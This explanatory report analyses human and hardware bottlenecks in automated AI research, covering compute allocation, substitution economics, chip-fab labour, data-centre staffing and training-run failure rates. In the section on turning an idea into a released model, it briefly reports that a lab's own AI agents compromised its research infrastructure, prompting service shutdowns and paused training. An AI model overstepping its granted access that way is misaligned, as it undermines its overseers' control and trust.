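# Human and hardware bottlenecks in automated AI research

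## What does it take to turn research into a better AI model?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems. If the new system is better at research than the one that helped build it, it can do more of the next round of work, and the process becomes an automated research loop. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and he thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. For most of the time since then, people did all of the work of AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now delegates a growing share of it to AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that trend points to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, "given enough compute".

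AI research needs compute, the field's word for the computing work that AI chips do. People build the factories that make the chips, repair the data centres that house them and decide which research to run on them. An automated research loop would still depend on human labour and judgement, and on a stock of hardware that grows only as fast as industry can build it. Either the people or the hardware could slow the loop down, and following a single improvement from the idea to the released model helps show where.

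### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher suspects that filtering a language model's training text more strictly would produce a better model for the same money. Many other ideas need the same chips, so somebody has to decide that this one deserves a test. Somebody then designs the test, chooses how to measure success, writes the code for the filter, and trains two small models, one on the old text and one on the newly filtered text. If the new filter gives a better model, somebody repeats the comparison with larger models, because a gain in a small model may not carry over to a large one. Somebody also has to judge the results, because an apparent gain may come from noise or a bug in the evaluation, or the model may have improved at arithmetic but become worse at conversation.

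*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, catalogues more than sixty research tasks and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI describes much the same steps in *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how it now does its research, and adds that a failure at any one of them can constrain the whole loop.

If the filter passes, the laboratory combines it with other successful changes in the final training run. Before committing to that run, it does experimental ones, often called "derisking runs", which Epoch AI counts separately. The final run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, while engineers watch for faults, restart it when hardware fails, and look for bugs and unsafe behaviour. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year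 since 2020, and sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months.

AI agents can do much of the middle of this sequence. OpenAI says its staff still choose what to work on, pick which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions on scaling up, halting or releasing a system. Those decisions can stop the work even when there is enough hardware. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that training depended on, restored it under tighter restrictions, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. In August it further restricted work on one model family, Astra. Within a week, although the chips were still available, Astra's allocation in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2 per cent. A rise in the use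 of other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop.

### Three uses for the same chips

Laboratories use compute in three ways. Training compute produces the model they release. Experimental compute tests ideas, as with the pairs of small models above. Inference compute runs finished models, both to answer customers' questions and to power the AI agents that write research code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as separate inputs in its model of AI progress, because a shortage of each could weaken the loop at a different point.

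Most research compute spending goes to exploration rather than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research compute spending with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $500 million out of $5 billion), and for 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The MiniMax figure depends on a very uncertain estimate for its video models, and without them it drops to about 12 per cent. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so exploration probably accounts for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

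Less is known about inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for what laboratories spend on inference for AI researchers, but they cite OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This matters for the loop because research, training and inference all draw on the same stock of chips, so a chip running an AI researcher cannot simultaneously run the experiment that researcher has proposed.

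### What lies underneath

The chips sit in data centres, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch AI compares to the power used by roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Construction crews build the data centres, electricians connect them, and technicians replace parts as they fail. Supplying the power takes generators, transformers and a grid connection, each with its own makers and crews.

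The chips come from fabs, factories that build circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. Machines do most of the handling, while technicians and engineers keep them running and look for whatever is lowering the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. To print the finest patterns, a fab needs an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Other firms supply high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. All of these suppliers have factories, staff and suppliers of their own. Hardly anyone in this supply chain does AI research, but automated AI research depends on all of it for more chips.

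### Necessary inputs and binding ones

It is tempting to go down this chain, find people at every link, and conclude that people limit the loop. That does not follow.

Suppose a chip fab's lithography machines can print 1,000 wafers a day, and its technicians can keep the rest of the plant running at up to 1,200. The technicians are necessary, because without them output would soon fall to zero. But doubling their number would leave output at 1,000, because the machines can't print any more. Lithography is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would currently raise output most. If the fab added machines that could print another 500 wafers a day, output would rise only to 1,200, and technicians would become the binding constraint even though nothing about their work had changed.

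One can make the same mistake about hardware. Training a model requires chips, but that alone doesn't show that more chips would speed up research more than better judgement about which experiments to run would.

A laboratory with money to spend can keep buying whichever of researchers or chips gives more progress per dollar until their returns are equal, and then both limit progress a little. Cunningham and colleagues use this to estimate returns from budgets. If a laboratory spends sensibly, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more of that input. A single input becomes the main bottleneck when money cannot quickly buy more of it. This is plausibly true of EUV machines, and could become true of human judgement in a laboratory where AI does everything else. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more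 of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### How easily one input replaces another

In the imaginary fab, extra technicians cannot replace a missing lithography machine. Most inputs can replace each other to some degree, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If chips become 10 per cent more expensive relative to researchers and a laboratory responds by using about 5 per cent fewer chips per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5. If it uses about 20 per cent fewer, the elasticity is 2. The scarcer input limits output when the elasticity is below 1, but the plentiful input can make up for it when the elasticity is above 1.

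A small calculation shows how much hangs on this number. Let research progress $Y$ depend equally on thinking $T$ and compute $K$, in the form economists usually choose for such problems:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 T^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, and at $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{TK}$. In this example, both inputs start at 1, and AI multiplies the thinking while compute stays at 1.

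| Elasticity of substitution | Rate of progress with 10 times the thinking | Rate of progress with 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is 0.5, going from ten times to a hundred times as much thinking adds almost nothing, and no amount of thinking would more than double the rate of progress. That limit assumes thinking and compute have equal weights. If compute had a quarter of the weight, the limit would be fourfold. With an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no limit.

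Arguments about automated research involve two elasticities of substitution that are easy to confuse. The task elasticity, σ_task, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, such as coding for judging results. It determines how much the tasks left to people hold back a laboratory in which AI does the rest. The compute elasticity, σ_compute, measures how easily research thinking, by people or AI, can substitute for research compute. It determines how much more thinking can make up for a fixed stock of chips. A low value for one is no evidence of a low value for the other. Cunningham and colleagues regard the main attempt to estimate the compute elasticity as inconclusive.

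*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists computer science and mathematics among the fields that abundant AI thinking would speed up most, because they advance through reasoning and simulation. It predicts smaller gains in fields such as particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is computer science but OpenAI's spending in 2024 looks like that of an experimental field.

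### Three loops at different speeds

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data on a fixed stock of chips, and the improved AI then does more of the same. These gains have been large even with people doing the work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A small experiment takes days, and a large training run takes months. Forethought sees two main obstacles to the loop: the length of training runs and the limited number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run. It argues that both could shrink as the loop goes on, because better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs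 need.

In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chips and the processes that make them, so that each chip does more. This takes years, because a new design has to be tested and manufactured before a laboratory can use it. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by expanding the factories and their suppliers, which also takes years. That expansion can start before robots contribute, because better models earn more money to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in their wider model but leave it out of their main calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower.

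Laboratories also gain chips without any help from these loops. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. One laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the laboratory takes a larger share. There is room for this because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI found in May 2026. That room will eventually run out, and continued scaling would then require the world to build compute faster. Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic economic changes, since AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

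A loop can speed research up and still fade. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. They track algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, and ask whether a 1 per cent rise in it raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. In simplified notation the condition is

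$$a + bc > 1$$

where $a$ is the direct effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones, $c$ is the percentage gain in AI capabilities from 1 per cent more efficiency, and $b$ is the percentage gain in the rate of improvements from 1 per cent more capability. In traditional industries $a$ is well below 1, so the loop through AI has to supply the rest. Take invented values of 0.4 for $a$, 0.35 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. The sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Now let experiments queue for chips, so that more capable AI researchers add only half as much as before. The sum falls to 0.75 and growth slows, even if AI is by then doing all of the research. A low elasticity of substitution has exactly this effect on $b$, and so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. The paper's own rough calibration, from September 2026, puts the present loop below the threshold, though strengthening.

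When AI does most of the research thinking, which input limits progress depends on the time span. Over a few months, the supply of new chips is limited to what existing factories can produce, and a laboratory can change little except how it uses its chips and how fast its people make decisions. Over several years, chip factories, power stations and workforces can all expand, perhaps with AI's help, so an input that limited progress at the start may no longer do so.

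## Why does an automated chip factory still need people?

A leading-edge fab is among the most automated factories in the world. Robots on ceiling rails carry wafers between hundreds or thousands of machines, which the industry calls tools, and software picks the next tool for each batch. Yet American chip companies complain that they cannot hire enough people for the fabs they are building. Most of those people would look after the tools or find out why chips are faulty.

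### How a fab makes chips

A blank wafer, 30 centimetres across, enters the fab and leaves about three months later carrying dozens of large AI processors or hundreds of smaller chips. The fab builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, one tool deposits a thin film, another coats it with light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the film, and other tools clean and measure the result. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so making one takes well over a thousand steps.

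Wafers travel in sealed pods of up to 25. An overhead vehicle lowers a pod onto a tool, the tool's robot arm takes the wafers out, and the tool runs a stored program. Keeping people away helps, because a flake of skin is far larger than the wires on a chip.

With so many steps, even tiny error rates are ruinous. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9 per cent of the chips intact, only 37 per cent would work at the end. At 99.99 per cent per step, about 90 per cent would. Large chips suffer most, because a larger area is more likely to catch a defect. If defects land at random, the yield is

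$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area of the chip and $D$ is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. An AI processor might measure 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of such chips would work, and at half that defect density 67 per cent would. Chipmakers do somewhat better in practice, because they can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip.

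Extra technicians could not raise output in the previous section's imaginary fab, but engineers who halved the defects on its large chips would raise output by about half without new machines. Finding defects can therefore be the bottleneck in a new fab, where yields start low. The possible gain shrinks as the fab matures. Once 90 per cent of the chips work, eliminating all defects would add only 11 per cent to output.

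### The work that people do

Technicians install, maintain, calibrate and repair the tools, while engineers design and troubleshoot the process steps, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

Technicians spend much of their time dealing with worn equipment. An etching tool removes material from the wafer with electrically charged gas, which also erodes parts of the chamber and leaves deposits on its walls. After a set number of wafers, a technician stops the tool, lets air into the chamber, replaces the worn parts and cleans the rest. The technician then pumps the air out and runs test wafers before putting the tool back into use. After a breakdown, a technician has to find the fault before following the same steps.

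People have to install and test each new tool before it can make chips. Crews connect it to power, cooling water, vacuum pumps, gas lines and exhaust pipes, and the manufacturer's engineers calibrate it. The fab's own engineers then qualify it by running test wafers until its results match those of the tools already in production. Two tools of the same model rarely behave identically, so the engineers adjust the settings of each one. A company that builds a fab has to repeat this process for hundreds of tools, in addition to spending years constructing the building.

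Facilities workers run the systems that the tools depend on. According to TechEd Magazine, they maintain the ultrapure water, vacuum, gases, chemicals and environmental controls. Some of the gases are toxic or catch fire on contact with air. A fault in these systems is worse than a broken tool because contaminated water can reach wafers in many tools at once.

Process engineers spend much of their time managing drift, the slow change in a tool's results as its parts age. A change that one step can tolerate may cause problems twenty steps later. The engineers decide how far each setting may vary and which one to adjust when the measurements change. They also keep revising the recipe to improve yield, which they must do without disrupting the rest of the process.

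The share of engineers and computer scientists in US fabs is probably closer to a quarter than to the widely repeated figure of 39 per cent. Karsten and Koslosky give 39 per cent as the share of scientists and engineers in the US fabrication workforce, citing the Semiconductor Industry Association. But in the Association's *Chipping Away* (2023), that figure is the share of engineers and computer scientists in the whole US chip industry, which includes 109,000 people who design chips or write design software. For manufacturing alone, which in that study includes the makers of chip tools, the assumed shares are 50 per cent technicians, 20 per cent engineers and 5 per cent computer scientists, with managers, administrators and other support staff making up the rest. These shares are based partly on expert opinion.

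### One defect, from detection to cure

In this invented example, the first steps in investigating a defect problem need no people. Inspection machines scan some of the wafers after an etching step, compare neighbouring chips that should be identical, and record every spot where they differ. One Monday, the count on some wafers jumps from about five particles to about forty, mostly along one edge. An electron microscope photographs a sample of the spots, and software sorts the pictures into known types such as scratches, particles and broken lines.

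A yield engineer now has to find out where the particles come from. The wafers have gone through thirty steps since their last clean inspection, so she compares their histories. Nearly all the bad ones went through both chamber A of one etching tool and cleaning machine 1, because the scheduling software tends to keep batches together. Sensor records show that pressure in chamber A has been slightly high since a technician replaced a part two weeks ago, but cleaning machine 1 started using new chemicals that same week. Even a skilled statistician couldn't reliably tell from these records which change is responsible, because both happened at about the same time and affected mostly the same wafers.

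So she needs wafers that have been through one suspect but not the other. She splits 24 wafers into four groups of six and sends each group by a different route.

| Etching chamber | Cleaning machine | Average particles per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 41 |
| A | 2 | 39 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 |

The count depends on the chamber and hardly at all on the cleaning machine. She uses six wafers per group because counts vary from one wafer to the next. The trial takes two days, and the tools make nothing the company can sell while the trial occupies them.

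It is still unclear what is wrong inside chamber A. The new part might be shedding material, a seal might be leaking, or the robot arm might be scraping the edge of each wafer. A technician opens the chamber and finds that the new part, a ring that surrounds the wafer, sits a fraction of a millimetre too high. Deposits have built up on its rim and begun to flake off. He refits the ring, cleans the chamber, closes it and checks for leaks. He then runs dummy wafers until the chamber has settled, followed by test wafers to confirm that the particles are gone and the chamber still etches at the right speed.

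The engineers still have to decide whether to scrap, clean or carry on with several hundred wafers that went through chamber A in the meantime. They add a height check to the maintenance instructions and inspect the rings in other chambers. They learn how much the fault reduced yield only weeks later, when the wafers reach their final electrical tests.

An AI system could do much of this work, such as comparing the wafers' histories within minutes and proposing the four-way trial. But no sensor measured the height of the ring, which was the decisive fact, so somebody had to open the chamber to find it. The trial wafers would also take just as long to run. If the investigation lasted ten days and the engineers spent three of them studying data and choosing tests, an AI that did this instantly would cut it to seven. A better first guess might also save a trial, and over many investigations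 that could matter more than faster analysis.

Fabs sometimes add a sensor for ring height after a fault like this one, but that only addresses a cause engineers already know about. The process and tools change every few years, and new faults appear that the old sensors weren't designed to detect.

### What AI already does in fabs

Machine learning has taken over several narrow jobs. It sorts images of defects. In predictive maintenance, software looks for sensor patterns that came before earlier breakdowns, so technicians can replace a part before it fails. Scheduling software decides which batch of wafers goes next, a hard problem because each wafer returns to the same kinds of tool dozens of times.

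Computers also design the masks, the stencils that carry each pattern into the lithography machine. Light spreads as it passes through such small shapes, so a square on the mask would print as a blob. Software distorts the shapes until the simulated print matches the intended pattern. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has adopted Nvidia software that runs this calculation on AI chips.

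In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of etching tools, built a simulated etching tool and had engineers and optimisation algorithms look for settings that met a target at the lowest cost. The engineers did better at the start, when the range of possible settings was huge, while the algorithms were cheaper once the target was close. When an expert engineer began the search and an algorithm finished it, the cost was half what the engineer needed alone. The result shows how much prior knowledge saves when every trial costs money. It is weak evidence about what AI can do in 2026, because those algorithms, unlike today's language models, started with no knowledge of etching.

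Companies that sell AI to fabs mostly present it as help for engineers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, David Park of Tignis, one such company, argues that AI cannot turn data into decisions by itself. Every tool produces terabytes of data a day, and people have to label it so that the AI leaves out, for example, readings from test chips that do not represent normal production. A capable AI could surely learn to leave those out. Park's other point, that fab staff have institutional knowledge somebody must pass on before the software is of much use, is harder to dismiss.

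Mark da Silva, who runs the smart-manufacturing programme at the trade association SEMI, goes further in the same article and calls the fully automated "lights-out" factory unrealistic. One reason he gives is that many fabs making older kinds of chip have tools that cannot fully support the newer software. This matters less for AI processors, which come from the newest fabs. He also expects people to keep building and programming the robots, though that is a prediction more about robotics than chipmaking.

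### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it into words. A technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound, or know that one chamber needs a few more dummy wafers than the manual specifies. According to TechEd Magazine, schools can teach electronics, measurement and general troubleshooting, but employers have to teach people how to diagnose faults in particular tools, partly because access to those tools is restricted. Karsten and Koslosky cite a survey in which companies reported that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of extra training.

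When Intel moves a process from its development fab to a production fab, its engineers cannot always tell which differences between the two will affect the result. So they reproduce everything that might, down to details of the plumbing, under a policy Intel calls Copy Exactly.

In July 2023, TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told investors that production at the company's first Arizona fab would start in 2025 rather than 2024. He said Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install equipment in a chip factory, and that TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. Arizona's building unions disputed this and accused the company of looking for cheaper foreign labour. Karsten and Koslosky give TSMC's account some support. They report that a shortage of skilled tradespeople, especially electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience, has delayed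 projects in Arizona and Ohio.

In January 2025 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the Arizona fab was making advanced chips with the same yield and quality as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. She had subsidised the project, so she had reason to praise it. If she was right, the new site caught up within a few years, with experienced people there to teach the local staff.

Such knowledge is also lost when the people who have it disperse. The United States has built few advanced fabs in recent decades, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) argues for steady construction partly because it keeps people with the necessary expertise employed. Software can preserve some of this knowledge. Tignis sells a system in which senior engineers record their rules for spotting trouble and the reasons for them, so someone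 who triggers a rule ten years later can see what its author was looking for. But the system captures only what engineers think to write down, and they may leave out the most useful knowledge because it is so familiar to them.

Acquiring tacit knowledge slows AI down, but perhaps only once. A company has to train each new engineer for one to two years, whereas an AI system that had learned to diagnose etching tools could run in every fab the company owns the next day. To learn this, the system would need maintenance records, sensor data and people to tell it what they found inside the chamber. Chipmakers have all of these, but both they and the toolmakers guard them closely. The time it takes to train human engineers is therefore a poor guide to how long AI would take.

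### How short of people are fabs?

If fabs were badly short of staff, the shortage could already be limiting the supply of chips. The evidence on staffing comes mostly from the United States, where the CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $52.7 billion to rebuild the industry. Most of that evidence is about future staffing.

Karsten and Koslosky analysed 3,441 job postings from 31 employers between January 2023 and April 2025. They selected companies that run fabs, then kept postings for production occupations whose descriptions included terms such as "etching" or "photolithography". Engineers were the largest group, followed by technicians and software developers. Skills in electronics manufacturing appeared 562 times as often as in US job postings generally, which helps explain why newcomers take so long to train. Postings are evidence of what employers want, but they don't measure how many jobs stay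 empty. Few of the postings came from TSMC or Samsung, two of the three companies that make the most advanced chips.

For actual vacancies, Karsten and Koslosky cite an industry estimate that the US was short about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers, and that 5 per cent of engineering positions were unfilled. A shortage of that size inconveniences employers but is unlikely to shut fabs down.

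In July 2026 the consultancy McKinsey, working with SEMI's charitable arm and a national training network, estimated that the US chip industry would need 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030. Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* reports that 104,000 of them would be engineers and 73,000 technicians. McKinsey expects about 62,000 workers to be available, which leaves a shortfall of 127,000 to 157,000. The lower figure is demand minus supply. The higher figure is 30,000 more, close to the 31,000 workers that CHIPS-funded programmes are supposed to add, so it probably assumes that those programmes add none.

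McKinsey's earlier report, *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024), estimated demand for workers by applying typical staffing ratios to the new capacity that companies had announced for US fabs, 2.9 million wafers between 2020 and 2029. This gave 107,000 workers, or about 37 for every 1,000 wafers. To estimate supply, the report assumed that the number of graduates would grow by 2 per cent a year, that 52 per cent of engineering graduates would become engineers, and that 3 per cent of those engineers would join the chip industry. On these assumptions, only about 16 of every 1,000 engineering graduates end up in the industry.

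A forecast of this kind is based on today's number of workers per wafer, so it can't be used to judge whether AI could do the work. If AI halved the number of new engineers needed in the 2026 estimate, the shortfall would drop by 52,000, to between 75,000 and 105,000. Companies also postpone fabs they have announced, which delays the need for workers.

*Chipping Away* uses a different method and gets a smaller number. It forecasts 115,000 new US jobs by 2030 and 67,000 technical ones that risk going unfilled. The economists estimated economy-wide shortages of technicians (20 per cent) and of engineers and computer scientists (39 per cent), then applied those rates to openings in the chip industry. They did not measure how well fabs actually recruit. Most technician hiring over the period would replace people who leave, with 91,700 replacements needed compared with 42,600 new jobs.

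The trade association and SEMI both represent companies that want public money for training and easier visas, so they have a reason to emphasise shortages. Employers' reports still help show which jobs are hardest to fill. In the 2026 study, 73 per cent of employers had significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48 per cent for technician jobs. Companies can train technicians quickly when they need them. One course in Arizona, designed with Intel and TSMC, takes ten days, and more than 900 people completed it. Many of those surveyed afterwards were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring.

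Engineers are in short supply largely because other employers compete for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* reports that most American engineering students choose better-paid fields such as software and AI. According to Quinn, Arizona could close its projected gap by recruiting about 5 per cent of the engineers and 2 per cent of the technicians in related industries. Chipmakers could attract more of these workers by paying more. If AI reduces the demand for programmers, more technical graduates may also choose careers in chipmaking, although they would still need the year or two of training.

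### Taiwan, Korea and the United States

Arizona is short of fab workers partly because most chipmaking happens in other countries. The United States did about 37 per cent of the world's wafer fabrication in 1990 but only 12 per cent in 2023. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced processors, and South Korea most of the high-bandwidth memory. Both have experienced engineers, nearby suppliers and companies that have kept building fabs. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that making chips in the United States may cost 30 to 45 per cent more than elsewhere, because of higher building and operating costs and smaller subsidies. Companies it surveyed rated American workers highly for quality and poorly for cost and availability.

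Comparable counts of workers are hard to find. A map by the SEMI Foundation gives 146,000 people for Taiwan, 104,000 for Korea and 450,000 for the Americas, without defining whom it includes. The American total probably includes many chip designers, so these figures don't show that Taiwanese fabs need fewer people. Still, a fairly small workforce, concentrated in Taiwan and Korea, appears to produce most of the hardware that AI depends on.

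If a TSMC fab in Arizona opens late because it lacks engineers, the world loses only the chips that TSMC cannot make in Taiwan instead. For now, TSMC has more of the workers it needs in Taiwan than in Arizona, and each technician it sends to Arizona leaves one fewer in Taiwan. Governments are deliberately paying for some of this duplication because they do not want to depend on one island for advanced chips.

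Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports that Asia also faces a projected shortfall, of more than 200,000 workers in Asia-Pacific by 2030, and gives a figure of more than 100,000 engineers for Europe. These appear to be the same McKinsey figures that Semiconductor Engineering quotes, so they should count as one estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, a rapid worldwide expansion would leave every region short of experienced engineers, and companies could no longer fill the gaps by transferring staff from other regions. AI that could diagnose faults and tune processes would then be most valuable in new fabs, where yields are lowest and experienced staff are scarcest.

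## Who keeps a data centre and a training run working?

AI chips run in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to thousands of other chips. In a large training run, some part fails every few hours or more often. Software now restarts most runs, often within minutes, by moving the work off the faulty machine. That machine stays faulty until a restart fixes it or somebody repairs it.

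### The people on site

AI chips sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, and the servers sit in tall racks. Oracle is a cloud company that supplies computing power to OpenAI. The main groups working on its campuses are technicians, facilities engineers, security teams and logistics staff, according to *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026).

Technicians look after the servers. A technician usually works through a queue of repair tickets, many of them opened automatically by monitoring software. If a server keeps losing contact with one of its chips, she slides the server out of its rack, replaces the faulty board and runs tests for several hours before returning it to service. If a network connection drops out every few minutes, she cleans the end of the optical fibre. If that doesn't help, she swaps the transceiver, the plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light,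 and then the cable. Between repairs, she installs new servers and packs up failed parts for the manufacturer.

Facilities engineers look after the building's own machinery. The electrical staff maintain transformers, switchboards, backup batteries and generators. They might test-run a generator, or service one of two parallel power supplies while the other carries the load. Throwing switches in the wrong order could cut power to thousands of chips, so they follow written procedures. The cooling staff maintain pumps, chillers and filters. In many AI data centres, liquid runs through metal plates on top of the chips, so they also test the coolant and check for leaks.

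Network engineers update the software on the switches that connect the servers, and trace errors to a particular cable or port. They can do much of this from another city and send a technician to the rack when something needs replacing. According to Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, large cloud companies can run many of their sites' functions remotely, whereas sites that rent space to many customers rely more on people in the building. Security guards check who enters and escort contractors, and logistics staff keep spare parts in stock.

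### How many people does this take?

Staff numbers vary widely between data centres because the sites themselves differ. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, gives a range of 50 to 400 permanent staff per data centre. Virginia's legislative auditor, as quoted by the recruitment vendor Classet, gives a figure of about 50 workers for a typical 250,000-square-foot building. Pitcock claims that Oracle typically has more than a thousand people per site as operations grow.

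Comparing staff with electrical power makes more sense. Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, estimates that as few as 23,000 people held permanent US data-centre jobs in 2024. The group assumes that Virginia's ratio of workers to power capacity applies nationally. Virginia had 5,050 megawatts, about a third of the US total, so the estimate implies roughly 1.5 workers per megawatt.

Oracle's claim gives a similar ratio. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, supplies 824 megawatts to its computers. If Pitcock's figure of a thousand people applied there, the site would have 1.2 workers per megawatt, looking after the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. It is reassuring that the two ratios roughly agree, since the campaign group has a reason to find few jobs and Oracle has a reason to find many. But neither figure is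 a direct count, and both may leave out engineers who work remotely.

At 1.5 workers per megawatt, OpenAI's fleet, which drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, would need about 2,900 people. Building data centres takes far more people. Abilene alone has employed more than 8,000 construction workers.

Data-centre operators nevertheless have trouble hiring. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 per cent of operators struggled to find qualified candidates, up from 46 per cent a year earlier, and that a third had trouble keeping staff. Thirty-eight per cent reported a shortage of electrical skills, up from 25 per cent in 2023, and the same share reported a shortage of junior and mid-level operations staff. In a separate 2025 survey of 470 owners and operators by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, 55 per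 cent said they had increased their spending on salaries over the previous year.

These surveys cover data centres of every kind, and most respondents to the 2026 survey had no racks dense enough for AI. AI companies can probably outbid other operators for workers. Epoch AI puts Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt, which is $7.6 million a year when spread over five years. If a worker costs $150,000 a year, 1.5 workers per megawatt cost $225,000, about 3 per cent as much. Doubling everyone's pay would therefore raise the cost of computing only slightly. Many of the extra workers would come from other data centres, and 28 per cent of the operators in the 2026 survey said that competitors had hired their staff away.

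### Why large runs keep stopping

Training splits one calculation across all the chips. In each step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest runs, groups of chips process their own batches of text and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They then combine the results before starting the next step. If one chip fails, the others normally have to wait.

Suppose a part fails on average once every $m$ hours, and a run uses $N$ such parts, which fail independently. Together the parts accumulate $N$ hours of use every hour, so the mean time between failures is

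$$M = \frac{m}{N}$$

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, gives an example in which each network link lasts five years on average. At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail about every 26 minutes.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Some later papers give about 2.8 hours because they also count 47 planned interruptions. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every 30 minutes.

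Other runs show how well the $1/N$ rule holds. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for two early models, BLOOM and OPT-175B. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure for jobs on 1,024 chips at Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on the cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's more recent experience at the largest scale. The last column of the table divides the total operating time of all the chips by the number of failures.

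| Run | Chips | Time between failures | Chip-years per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 3.7 to 7.4 |
| Solar Open | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.5 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | under 8.4 hours | under 1 |
| Meta research jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Meta's largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

The sources don't all count the same events, so small differences between them mean little. But the number of chips varies 260-fold, while the operating time per failure varies only about eightfold. This suggests that large runs fail so often mainly because they use so many chips. The age of the hardware also matters. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions when training on newly introduced chips.

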